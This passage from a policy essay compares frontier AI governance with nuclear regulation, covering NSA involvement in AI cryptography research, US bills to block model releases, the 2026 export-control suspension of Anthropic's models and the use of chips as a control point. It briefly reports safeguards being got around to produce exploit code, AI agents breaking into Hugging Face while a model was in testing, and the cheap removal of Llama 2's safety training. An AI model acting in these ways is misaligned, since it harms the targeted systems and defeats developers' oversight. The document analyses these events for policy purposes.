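In penetration testing, government hackers attack the developer's systems and report what they find, much as the NRC's mock attackers do at a reactor. The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects the government's own, already does this free for defence contractors, as does the civilian cybersecurity agency CISA. The NSA has had an AI security unit since 2023. AP's *National Security Agency is starting an artificial intelligence security center* (2023) reported that the unit was placed inside the agency's existing centre for working with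 private industry.

Secure sites are the most expensive item. Besides guarded rooms, they need hardware that keeps the weights encrypted or sealed off even while a model is running. Chip makers sell early versions, but as of RAND's 2025 report, nobody had used them at the scale of a frontier data centre. Government agencies that have large secure computers could build and test prototypes.

### When help becomes control

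Firms gain from this assistance, but it also lets officials see their research, and officials may object to what they find. In July 2026 Anthropic was still openly publishing its models' code-breaking work. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described better attacks on a proposed digital signature scheme and on a weakened version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind. Neither attack threatened any system in use.

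Later findings were more serious. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports private talks, beginning in the summer, in which Anthropic, OpenAI and to a lesser extent Google told the NSA and CAISI that they were making unexpectedly fast progress on mathematics that could help break encryption. The administration asked the companies to pause. Intelligence officials feared, among other things, that China would steal the work. heise's *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause AI cryptography research* describes a narrower request, under which only tightly defined teams would do such research, in close coordination with the NSA.

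On 2 December the NSA told the operators of national security systems to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography, newer methods designed to withstand quantum computers. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) reproduces the notice, in which the agency disclosed that AI companies had reported discoveries affecting some cryptography now in use. Three government offices said in a statement the same day that there was no immediate and widespread threat, according to MeriTalk's *NSA Urges Immediate Post-Quantum Acceleration for National Security Systems*.

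Three days later, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) said in a joint statement that they had separately found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models. They had promptly told the government and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. They had also restricted access to the findings and would not publish their methods. The weaknesses do not affect the official post-quantum standards, and both companies now plan to finish moving their own systems to post-quantum methods in the first half of 2027.

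It is unclear whether the research stopped. The joint statement announces no pause, and AFP's *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (2026) treats it as apparent confirmation that testing continues. But The Block's *NSA weighs restrictions on AI-powered cryptography research* (2026) cites Reuters' sources as saying that all three companies had paused, Anthropic since October and Google since November. Both accounts could be true if the companies stopped looking for new attacks but still test each model's capabilities before releasing it.

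So far this was arguably good security assistance. The companies reported a danger, the government warned the people who most needed to know, and everyone gained time to replace the weak systems. The rules the NSA is now considering would go further. According to Reuters' sources, they could require security clearances for people who do sensitive cryptography work in the AI industry, give the NSA a first look at significant findings, and limit commercial models' ability to find weaknesses.

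RAND's proposal uses clearances to let employees receive the government's secrets, while the NSA's rules would require them for the company's own research, so officials could decide who works on it. Foreign citizens, who make up a large share of AI researchers, normally cannot get a clearance. The NSA has reason to focus on people, because limits on outgoing data do little to protect a mathematical idea that an employee can memorize. But requiring clearances for this research is close to reviving Restricted Data for a branch of mathematics.

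The security expert Christopher Soghoian told Reuters that the effort would fail because foreign companies would do the research that American ones could not. Delay can still help while banks and governments replace their systems, provided they know how urgently they need to do so. Secrecy makes that urgency harder to judge. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, complained that he has to rely on "whisper networks" and the honesty of the AI companies to make security decisions.

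The NSA also has a conflict of interest, somewhat like the AEC's. It protects American communications and breaks into foreign ones, so if it saw every new attack first, it would sometimes have a reason to keep one secret and use it. A civilian agency could receive the findings instead, but VandeHei considers the NSA the only federal agency with the skill and staff to test the top models. Reuters could not establish whether the proposals will become binding or who would enforce them. Even if the government only makes a request, the companies may find it hard to refuse a few months after the government forced Anthropic to withdraw Mythos 5 and Fable 5.

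## How a state can block a release: proposed laws and practice in 2026

Congress has never given a federal agency the power to approve or refuse the release of a frontier model. When the Commerce Department forced Mythos 5 and Fable 5 offline in June 2026, it relied on export-control law, which is meant to keep sensitive goods and know-how from foreign rivals. Companies and members of Congress have proposed several laws specifically for controlling model releases. The proposals differ on who should test a model, who can stop it and on what grounds, how quickly this should happen, and how a developer can challenge a decision.

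### Tests without a pass mark

In September 2025, U.S. Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced one of the earliest bills, S. 2938, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*. It would have the Department of Energy, which runs the nuclear weapons laboratories, test every model trained with more than 10^26 operations. Developers would have to take part and, on request, hand over their code, training data and model weights. Anyone who released a model without complying would owe at least $1 million a day, with no maximum.

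But the bill sets no pass mark, and its fines are for refusing the test, not for a bad result. The developer gets a formal report on the risks that the testers found, and could release the model immediately even if the report shows that it helps people build biological weapons.

An official could still use the bill to hold a model back. The bill sets no deadline for finishing a test and gives developers no right of appeal, so the department could keep asking for more material and treat the developer as out of compliance until the material arrived. Hawley and Blumenthal also intended the tests to lead to stricter rules. Within 360 days, the energy secretary would have to recommend a permanent oversight system, including licensing requirements. The programme would also draw up options for managing AI that exceeds human abilities, including "potential nationalization".

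OpenAI's plan for CAISI, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), has no pass mark either, but it deals with delay in the opposite way. It asks Congress to set a deadline for each evaluation. If CAISI missed the deadline for lack of staff or hardware, the developer could release the model without penalty. This protects developers from a slow agency, but a later Congress could effectively end the tests by cutting CAISI's budget. The plan does ask Congress to fund CAISI properly first, and the tests would become mandatory only once CAISI had the capacity to run them.

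After an evaluation, the developer would have to publish the findings and explain what it did about them. Any pressure to hold back a dangerous model would come from customers, journalists and the threat of lawsuits. Both plans belong to the standards-and-monitoring model, since the developer decides whether to release.

### Anthropic's list of violations

Amodei wants the government to be able to block a dangerous model. His company's detailed proposal, Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026), is more tentative. It sets out a range of options for this power and suggests that lawmakers could begin with a lighter version. The rules would cover developers that train models with more than 10^25 operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research.

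The developer would test its own models for the four risks that Amodei names, and an outside evaluator would review the results and publish an opinion. A government agency would then look for one of four violations:

- the developer has not completed or published the required reports
- the evaluator was unqualified or had a conflict of interest
- the evaluator did not get enough time or access
- the developer's assessment or the evaluator's found a significant risk of catastrophe, even with safeguards in place

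The agency could seek fines, a ban on releasing further models until the developer fixed the problem, or, in extreme cases, limits on models already in use. Under one option, it would have to ask a court for any of these measures. If a catastrophe seemed imminent, it could act before going to court, but its order would lapse unless a court upheld it within a set period. Developers could challenge a decision through a fast court procedure. The agency would also have to treat equally capable models alike.

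Another option would bar the regulator from acting on its own view of the risk, so the power to block a release would depend largely on the outside evaluator. If an intelligence agency learned that a foreign army had found a way to turn a model into a weapon, the regulator could act only if an evaluator agreed or someone had broken the rules on paperwork and access. Anthropic would reduce the risk of evaluators being too lenient with developers by having the government rate evaluators and randomly assign good ones to high-stakes cases.

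The bill that Anthropic later drafted is narrower. According to Baker Botts, the government could block a model only to prevent a foreseeable and imminent disaster that would kill or badly injure over 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its developer's control. Automated research, the fourth risk in the framework, is no longer a ground for blocking. Evaluators would have 72 hours to report an imminent danger to the Department of Commerce, which would have to persuade a federal judge in Washington, DC.

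None of the hacking incidents that developers have disclosed caused close to that much harm. But a judge would be ruling on what a model might soon do, which nobody can yet measure reliably. Each side would bring experts, and the government's experts would need a lot of access to the model to be convincing.

| | Who tests | Who can stop a release | Grounds | Speed | Appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
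| S. 2938 | Energy Department | Nobody, if the developer takes part | Not taking part | No deadline for tests | None in the bill |
| OpenAI's blueprint | CAISI | Nobody | None | Release allowed if CAISI misses its deadline | No decision to appeal |
| Anthropic's framework | Developer, then outside evaluator | Agency, possibly only through a court | Four listed violations | Provisional orders in emergencies | Fast court review |
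| Anthropic's draft bill | Developer, then registered evaluator | Federal judge, at Commerce's request | Near-term risk of mass casualties or over $1 billion in damage | Evaluators report imminent danger within 72 hours | A court decides from the start |

### The bills of 2026

In July 2026 two bipartisan pairs of House members each introduced a bill. The more elaborate one, by Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, is the U.S. House's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). Under it, private organisations licensed by the Commerce Department would assess the largest developers, meaning those with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending across three years. The bill would mainly give the government information, as *Congress moves at tech pace* points out, but it also includes an emergency authority.

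Under the bill's unusual definition of acceptable risk, a developer has done enough if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. A model expected to lead to new medicines could therefore carry more risk than one that wrote advertisements. The NRC's core-damage goal, by contrast, is the same however much electricity a plant produces. Officials can also raise the bill's threshold of 10^26 operations but not lower it, even though developers keep finding ways to get more capability from less computing.

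Under Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran's AI Kill Switch Act, the Department of Homeland Security would make companies keep the ability to shut down their AI systems, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Companies would report serious incidents within 15 days, and the department could then order a slowdown or shutdown after consulting Commerce and intelligence officials. Companies that defied an emergency order would face penalties of up to $20 million a day.

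The bill covers only systems that cost over $100 million to train and, where the operator offers them to others, earned the operator at least $500 million in the previous year. A new model has no earnings from the previous year, so the bill might not cover one like Fable 5, which had been on sale for three days when the government acted, unless the department treated it as a new version of an older product.

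On 16 September John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, asked the Senate to pass his AI Emergency Button Act by unanimous consent, which is quicker because it skips the vote but fails if any senator objects. The bill would require a kill switch but let the company decide when to use it. Rand Paul of Kentucky objected, though the bill can still go through the usual procedure. Paul asked whether doctors would have to build kill switches into software that checks prescriptions, and proposed a committee to study the subject instead, according to Anews' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026).

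In July the Office of Sen. Warner (2026) announced the Secure AI Development Act, a bill by Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, that would require secure testing before the most advanced models are deployed. Belmore (2026) reports in *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection* that a Republican objection blocked an AI safety bill from Warner at the end of September, while two of his other bills, on hospital cybersecurity and customer service at the tax agency, passed the Senate.

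The most ambitious Senate effort never became a bill. Negotiators from both parties discussed a "duty of care" that would let the commerce secretary demand proof that developers were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026). Their draft would also have let the government block unsafe models and overridden state AI laws, according to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026). Everett and Gold's *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (2026) reported that the talks had stalled by 29 September, the day of the White House accord.

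Democrats then won both chambers in November. They will hold the Senate 56 to 44, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Lieu, now in the House leadership, wants to pass his bill before the new Congress meets in January. But President Trump has resisted anything that might slow the industry, according to the Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026). Overriding a veto would take two-thirds of both chambers.

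### Brussels and Beijing

The European Union's AI Act already allows the European Commission to have a model removed from the market. A developer does not need permission to launch, but the Commission can investigate afterwards. If it then has serious and well-founded concerns about a large-scale risk, it can require the developer to reduce the risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It may first negotiate with the developer and make any resulting commitments binding. The developer can challenge the Commission's decision in EU courts. This procedure is fairer than sending a developer a letter without warning, but it is probably much slower.

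China comes closer to requiring a true licence. Since August 2023, its interim rules on generative AI have required a security assessment and registration for services that could influence public opinion or mobilise people. In practice, a company needs approval from the Cyberspace Administration, the internet regulator, before it can offer a chatbot to the Chinese public. The accompanying technical standard lists 31 kinds of risk, starting with violations of "core socialist values". Under the standard, a model should refuse at least 95 per cent of a set of forbidden questions and no more than 5 per cent of a set of harmless ones.

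China has a pass mark, which the American proposals lack, but its test mostly covers what a chatbot tells the public. The rules exempt companies that develop or use a model without offering it to people in mainland China. A model that is very good at hacking could still pass if its answers to political questions were acceptable.

### From a voluntary review to an order

The American events of 2026 began in April, when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but chose on its own not to release it generally because it judged the model too good at finding software flaws (Center for AI Safety, *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it*). According to Amodei, the model had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser.

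Over the next few weeks, the White House argued about how much time the government should have to examine such models. A draft order in May allowed up to 90 days, while some industry officials wanted 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). Trump rejected that draft and signed a version with 30 days on 2 June.

The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) gave officials 60 days to set up a voluntary system for early government access to some AI models. The director of the NSA would use classified tests to decide which models were "covered frontier models". Developers could give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and could choose those partners together with officials. The tests were to measure only hacking ability, so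 a model that was dangerous in some other way, such as by helping someone make a biological weapon, might not qualify. Under a final clause, nothing in the section authorised a compulsory licence or advance clearance for releasing a model.

A week later, on 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to a small group of partners. The voluntary review did not exist yet. Both used the same model, but Fable had strong safeguards against hacking and Mythos had fewer.

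### Eighteen days offline

On Friday 12 June, at 5:21 p.m., Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, requiring it to get a licence before giving any foreign national, anywhere in the world, access to either model. The rule also applied to its own foreign employees. Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), a commentary by Spencer Fane, the law firm that later represented one of Anthropic's customers in court. Lutnick had not barred Americans from using the models, but Anthropic had no quick way to check its users' nationality, so it cut off everyone.

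Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties but did not explain why the restrictions were necessary, according to a Bloomberg report carried by News Times, *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). David Sacks, Trump's former chief adviser on AI, gave the fullest early account of the government's reasons, which Rozenshtein quotes in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026). Sacks said that a trusted partner, reportedly Amazon, had shown how to get around Fable's safeguards and obtain something like a working cyber weapon. He said that the administration had asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that Anthropic had refused.

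Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, told a House committee in July that the decision rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks of spreading the model, not on a phone call from Amazon. He also confirmed that other departments had not reviewed the order, because a letter of this kind did not require their review (S&P Global, 2026).

In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic disputes the danger. It accepts that Amazon's researchers got Fable to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. But when Anthropic gave the same task to older and weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and its own small Haiku 4.5, they could all write the same code. If that is right, the trick gave attackers almost nothing new. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but it named the models, so others can check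 the claim. The government has published no evidence for its side.

Lutnick lifted the controls in two steps. On 26 June he first allowed Anthropic to release Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations and let its foreign staff use the model again. He wrote that talks had produced "significant progress" and that Anthropic had promised to work with the government on standards and releases, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards than the model that came back later, but the government knew who its users were.

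On 30 June Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models, citing his bureau's evaluation of the "diversion risks now presented" (Fox Business, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*). In export control, "diversion" means that a product ends up with the wrong user. Fable became publicly available again the next day.

Since 12 June, Anthropic had addressed the complaint about Fable by training a new filter that blocked Amazon's technique more than 99 per cent of the time, though it also interrupted more harmless programming work. CAISI's researchers tested the old and new safeguards and, by Anthropic's account, found both extraordinarily strong. Anthropic had also given the government a role in future releases by committing to provide early access to models and their safeguards, warn quickly about ways around those safeguards, contribute staff and computing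 to joint research, and work on a voluntary standard for the whole industry.

### OpenAI waits for a green light

On 26 June, the day of Lutnick's second letter, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. Sam Altman called this "bad news" and said OpenAI had planned to open the model to everyone but was following a government request. On 8 July, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, Axios reported that the administration had cleared a broad launch. OpenAI had waited twelve days, compared with the 30 in the June order, although it had not been ordered to wait.

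The administration reportedly finished its voluntary framework in early August but did not publish it. On 4 August five Democratic senators asked the administration to explain its standards for judging a model's risk to national security, which *Gillibrand, Schiff, And Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (Office of Sen. Gillibrand, 2026) calls opaque.

### Is using a model an export?

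Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) examines the two legal provisions Lutnick cited. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows temporary controls on emerging technology essential to national security. A regulation lets the Commerce Department inform a company privately that it needs a licence because a product might reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. Commerce has sent such "is informed" letters fairly often to stop chip sales to China, according to Just Security, but it had never used this regulation to restrict every foreigner in every country.

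The main legal doubt is whether a person who types a question into Fable has received an export. Sending the model's weights abroad would clearly be an export, but the weights stay on Anthropic's servers and the user sees only an answer. In 2009, 2011 and 2014 the export-control bureau advised companies that remote use of software is not an export if the user receives no underlying technology or source code. In January 2026 the House passed a bill to bring remote access under export law, which suggests that members thought existing law did not cover it.

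The government could reply that a user can extract a model's abilities by asking it a huge number of questions and training another model on the answers, a practice called distillation. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* counters that engineers can also work backwards from an ordinary finished program to something like its source code, yet the rules do not treat showing such a program to a foreigner in the United States as an export. Rozenshtein suggests a better theory, that particular answers might count as controlled technology if they help someone build a cyber weapon. This could justify banning those answers, but to ban all foreign use, the government would also have to show that Anthropic's filters could not block them.

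Even if a court accepted the government's reading, export law would be an unreliable way to block a release because it restricts only foreigners' access. Americans lost access to Fable only because Anthropic could not tell them apart from foreign users. A developer that verified its customers' nationality could comply with a similar letter and keep selling to Americans.

### Speech, property and a day in court

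A new statute would settle the argument about exports, but it would still have to satisfy the Constitution. American courts are suspicious of any rule that makes people get permission before they publish. In 1999 a federal appeals court ruled that requiring export licences for encryption source code violated free speech. The court withdrew the opinion to rehear the case, but the government loosened the rules before the court could do so.

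The best-known ruling in the other direction comes from the nuclear field. In March 1979 a federal judge used the Atomic Energy Act's rules on Restricted Data to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article about how hydrogen bombs work. Six months later a newspaper printed much the same information, and the government dropped the case.

A rule for models that stay on a developer's servers is probably easier to defend against a free-speech challenge, because selling access looks more like a service than a publication. In 2025 a federal judge in Florida declined, early in a lawsuit, to treat a chatbot's output as protected speech. Publishing weights is closer to publishing source code. In 1965 the Supreme Court required film censors to decide quickly and to go to court themselves if they wanted to ban a film. Anthropic's draft bill would meet a similar test much more easily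 than Lutnick's letter would.

Having to compensate developers is a smaller obstacle, at least for short suspensions. The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay for property it takes, but in 2002 the Supreme Court ruled that a 32-month halt to building around Lake Tahoe was not automatically a taking. Anthropic would have had little chance of compensation for its 18-day suspension. A permanent ban on an expensive model would give a developer a stronger claim, though a court would also consider the danger and what the developer could reasonably have expected.

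Compulsory testing may also require developers to disclose trade secrets. In a 1984 case about Monsanto's pesticide data, the Supreme Court held that trade secrets are property, and that the government may owe compensation if it reveals them after promising confidentiality. It also held that a regulator can demand such data as a condition of selling a product, so long as the company knows the terms. The June order commits the government to protecting developers' intellectual property. S. 2938 would let the Energy Department ask for a model's weights, but it has no clause on trade secrets.

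Export orders are also hard to challenge in court. The 2018 law exempts the department's export decisions from the statute that people normally use to challenge federal agencies, so a challenger has to argue that officials exceeded their powers or violated the Constitution. On 23 June, Legion LegalTech, a software company that had built its platform on Fable 5 and had employees in Canada, asked a federal court in Washington to cancel the order, according to The Next Web (2026). Legion dropped the case when access returned, before any court had ruled, as Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026) confirms. A government that lifts each order within a few weeks could keep issuing them for years without a judge deciding whether it has the power to do so.

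### Licensing without a statute?

The Center for American Progress, a think tank close to the Democratic Party, argues that these steps amount to a licensing system that Congress never approved. In its view, the president now decides what standards a model must meet, who gets it early and when the public may have it.

Officials have made statements that are hard to reconcile with a voluntary review. Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* quotes a post in which Lutnick wrote that his staff had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5". When a congressman asked Kessler how the government could make the next developer come forward, Kessler answered that companies now knew the bureau had "tools at our disposal" to limit a model's spread if they skipped the voluntary route.

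The think tank goes too far when it also calls the export controls a stark contradiction of the June order. The order's disclaimer covers only its own section on model releases, and another clause preserves departments' existing powers. Lutnick claimed to be using one of those powers, so he did not need authority from the order, though he may have been wrong about export law.

A licence is permission that someone must have before starting. Anthropic released Fable without asking, and the government stopped it afterwards. After seeing this, OpenAI held back GPT-5.6 until officials were satisfied, so the licensing claim fits GPT-5.6 well. The evidence that it describes a whole system covers only two developers and about four weeks, although Kessler's warning gives every other developer a reason to do as OpenAI did.

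"Licensing" is in some ways too generous a word for this process. A company that wants to run a reactor can read the criteria, gets the NRC's reasons in writing and can challenge a refusal in court, whereas model developers faced a classified threshold, a framework the public could not read and a letter with no reasons in it. Outsiders cannot tell whether such a system treats companies equally. There are grounds to suspect that it does not, since the Pentagon was already fighting Anthropic in court, the government reportedly had no plans to put similar controls on comparable models, and the defence secretary publicly celebrated the order. But two weeks later officials also delayed a model from Anthropic's main rival, which hostility to Anthropic alone would not explain.

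The Center for American Progress accepts that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate. It wants Congress to allow temporary restrictions, with public disclosure, access to the courts and perhaps a congressional override.

### Models that stay inside and weights that get out

Some dangers arise before release, so a decision about release comes too late to prevent them. S. 2938 and the FRONTIER Act both define deployment as giving outsiders access, and the 30-day period in the June order ends at the first release to partners. None of the three covers internal use. The AI Kill Switch Act has the same gap, even though Lieu and Moran introduced it two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in. The Act covers systems that companies offer to others and excludes incidents during structured testing, but the agents that broke into Hugging Face were using an unreleased model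 in a test.

Some of the proposals ask for information about internal use. OpenAI would have outside assessors review it periodically, and Anthropic would include internal models in its risk reports if they were substantially riskier than the ones it sells. The FRONTIER Act would make developers explain how they decide whether to use a model themselves. It would also make any loss of control a reportable incident, while California's law counts only those that cause death or injury. None of these measures would let an official stop internal use in advance.

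In a letter published by the campaign group ARI (2026), a coalition that includes Consumer Reports and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund asked the Senate for examinations of models before both internal and external deployment. Developers constantly produce new versions of their models, so a government check on each one would be unworkable. A check before a new model first gets access to the internet or to the developer's research code might be manageable.

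Once a model's weights are published, no EU recall, Homeland Security shutdown order or emergency court ruling can reach the copies that other people have downloaded. S. 2938 at least counts publishing weights as deployment, so testing would have to come first. The FRONTIER Act treats publication as a change that can require a new assessment of catastrophic risk. Export law is weakest here because its rules exempt software that is already widely available.

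A national law can do little about foreign models, including those with published weights. Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was one of the models that reproduced Fable's exploit code in Anthropic's tests. Lutnick could not make Moonshot withdraw the model, so if Anthropic's tests are right, the 18-day shutdown did very little to keep this ability from hackers abroad.

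## Which parts of the nuclear comparison carry over to AI

Governing AI "like nuclear power" involves six separate jobs, and a difference between AI and nuclear power that makes one job much harder may hardly affect another. The speed of AI development, for example, is a big problem for an official who has to approve each new model, but a much smaller one for a guard who has to keep thieves away from the weights. Critics of the comparison can list many other differences, including published weights, which are unlike anything nuclear regulation has had to deal with. These differences don't by themselves justify the conclusion, which critics often draw, that AI needs an entirely different approach.

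| Nuclear power | Frontier AI | Function it weakens most | Function it leaves largely intact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scarce material that inspectors can count | Files that anyone can copy | Protecting against theft | Deciding on the first release |
| One main product, electricity | Uses across the economy | Deciding on release, because a refusal costs more | Checking the developer |
| Began as a state monopoly | Began in private firms | Owning and operating, if the state wants to do either | Setting standards |
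| Takes years to build | New versions every few weeks | Deciding on each release | Checking the developer |
| Design settled before construction | Abilities discovered by testing | Setting standards in advance | Withdrawing a model that is still on the developer's servers |
| Danger obvious since 1945 | Danger in dispute | Setting strict standards | Protecting against theft |

### Stolen designs and stolen weights

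Even when nuclear secrets leaked, the scarcity of bomb material slowed efforts to build a weapon. Soviet spies obtained a detailed description of the American plutonium bomb in 1945, and *The Progressive* eventually printed its article on the hydrogen bomb. Neither leak was enough by itself to produce a bomb. The Soviet Union did not test its copy until August 1949, largely because it first had to build a reactor and a chemical plant to make the plutonium.

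A model's weights are the finished product, so a thief can run them the same day on rented servers. A September 2026 essay in the American journal Foreign Affairs stresses that models can be copied, transferred and adapted, according to a Romanian account, Digi24's *„Norocul se poate epuiza”. Bomba atomică nu este un model*. Adaptation matters because it can undo a developer's safeguards. In 2023, Simon Lermen and colleagues removed most of the safety training from Meta's Llama 2 models for less than $200 each.

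Toby Ord, whose study of the Manhattan Project Hatz reviews, expects that the key ideas of a secret AI project would leak too, even under security as tight as at Los Alamos, and that rivals would be close behind. He rejects plans to leave safety research until just before powerful AI arrives, because such a small lead would give the developer very little time to do it.

However, the developer holds every copy of a model until the first one leaves its control, so a decision on the first release can still be effective. A model on its developer's servers is even easier to shut down than a reactor. Anthropic cut off every user of Fable 5 on the evening Lutnick's letter arrived, whereas reactor fuel needs cooling for years after a shutdown.

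### One product or thousands

Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn begin their 2025 critique for AI Frontiers with AI's wide range of uses. Nuclear technology has two major uses, weapons and power, and nuclear power supplies less than a tenth of the world's energy. AI is useful in almost every industry, so Horowitz and Kahn would rather govern it through the bodies that already oversee particular products and activities, from bank loans to weapons testing.

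They are right that this changes the consequences of a refusal. If the NRC refuses a reactor, the utility can build a gas plant and its customers may never notice. When Lutnick blocked Fable 5, all kinds of businesses lost a tool at once. An official who knows this will hesitate or look for a narrower restriction, such as letting only vetted organisations use the model.

But regulating each use can't replace supervision of the developer. A bank regulator can check how a bank uses a model to approve loans, but no regulator of a particular industry would have been watching when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, because the model was still in testing and had no customers. Horowitz and Kahn also recommend copying several existing bodies, including the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), a licensing agency that decides whether a company may sell a new medicine. Replacing the nuclear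 comparison with the FDA would mean more state control than OpenAI's blueprint offers.

Horowitz and Kahn also point out that having more physics PhDs can help a country build weapons of mass destruction, yet governments don't regulate degrees the way they regulate weapons. In other words, knowledge alone is a poor target for control. The problem with this argument is scale. A doctorate takes years and produces one physicist, who may refuse to help, while anyone with the weights of a capable model can run many copies and train them not to refuse.

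Medicines and aircraft also provide a precedent that nuclear power lacks, because both industries developed privately before governments regulated them. Americans had been flying for more than 20 years when Congress required federal licences for pilots and aircraft in 1926, partly because the industry asked for them. Until 1938, the year after a poisonous medicine killed more than 100 people, drug companies could sell new medicines without showing federal officials that they were safe. AI's private origin is therefore a much bigger obstacle to state ownership than to licensing.

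### Approving something that keeps changing

The company behind the two newest American reactors, at Vogtle in Georgia, applied for its licence in 2008, received it in 2012 and brought the reactors into service in 2023 and 2024. The NRC had four years to study the plans and more than a decade to watch the construction. By contrast, if five AI developers each released a model every six weeks, and each model needed a 30-day examination, testers would have to complete about 43 examinations a year, with three or four always under way.

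The NRC can also calculate from drawings and physics how much power a reactor will produce, and the owner needs permission to raise that output. With AI, governments often learn what a system can do only after training or even deployment, as Haydn Belfield acknowledges in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*. A model can also gain abilities without any change to its weights when customers connect it to new tools, so an approval that an evaluator gave in good faith can be wrong a month later.

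Belfield would still like regulators to eventually approve the largest training runs in advance, as they do for rocket launches and certain dangerous biological experiments. A developer would submit a case covering the abilities it expects the model to have, its security and its plans for testing. Officials could use this to judge the precautions but not the model itself, which wouldn't exist yet. Approval would therefore resemble a reactor's construction permit, but officials would have much less engineering detail to review.

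AI also has no obvious point at which regulation should begin. Horowitz and Kahn observe that even one old, crude nuclear weapon changes a country's position in the world, while the value of AI rises gradually with performance. Unlike a law against owning a bomb, a law on frontier models needs a threshold, and someone has to keep updating it.

Nuclear regulation has a good way to handle frequent small changes. Under 10 CFR 50.59, owners can alter their plants without asking the NRC if the change meets eight criteria. For example, it must not cause more than a minimal increase in the likelihood of a known accident or make a new type of accident possible. The owner writes down its reasoning, and inspectors can read it. An AI law could treat routine updates the same way and save full examinations for models that are much more capable or get new kinds of access. A developer would be less sure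 than a reactor owner that a change met the criteria, since it would have to rely on tests, but this seems much more workable than fully examining every update.

### Chips as fissile material

The strongest parallel is between fissile material and the chips that developers use to train models. Chips are physical, expensive and extremely hard to make. Belfield counts only 1 to 3 companies at many steps of the AI supply chain, compared with 6 to 59 manufacturers for each of the dual-use goods controlled by the Nuclear Suppliers Group, a club of exporting countries. Horowitz and Kahn, who reject the parallel, agree that the AI supply chain is concentrated. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, dominates the production of the most advanced chips and depends on machines from a single Dutch supplier, ASML, while Nvidia dominates chip design.

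The supplier counts slightly overstate how much easier chips are to monitor than nuclear materials, because they cover dual-use nuclear goods, such as special valves and machine tools, which also have ordinary industrial uses. Four companies do nearly all of the world's commercial uranium enrichment. Even so, a government that wants to know who could train a frontier model has only a few chip factories to watch.

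Belfield would give every advanced chip a number in a registry, track its ownership and audit a random sample. To look for secret training runs, an auditor could send a mathematical puzzle to randomly chosen chips in a data centre. A late response may mean that the chip is busy with an undeclared run, and the auditor learns nothing else about the work. Developers that refused oversight would not get enough chips to train a frontier model, which would give the government something like the leverage the AEC had when it leased reactor fuel.

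Girish Sastry and colleagues, who developed much of the case for governing AI through chips, see limits to the parallel. As Hatz reports, they note that chips are harder to detect than uranium because they are not radioactive. This is certainly true of a few chips in a crate, but a frontier training run takes far more than that. An Nvidia H100, a chip introduced in 2022, can realistically do about 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second. To complete 10^26 operations in 100 days, or 8.64 × 10^6 seconds, a developer needs:

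10^26 ÷ (4 × 10^14 × 8.64 × 10^6) ≈ 29,000 chips

These chips, with their servers and cooling, would draw about 40 megawatts, as much as 30,000 American homes. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) treats 8 kg of plutonium as enough for a bomb, and one person could carry that. So the quantity of chips that matters is probably easier to find than a bomb's worth of plutonium, even though individual chips are harder to find.

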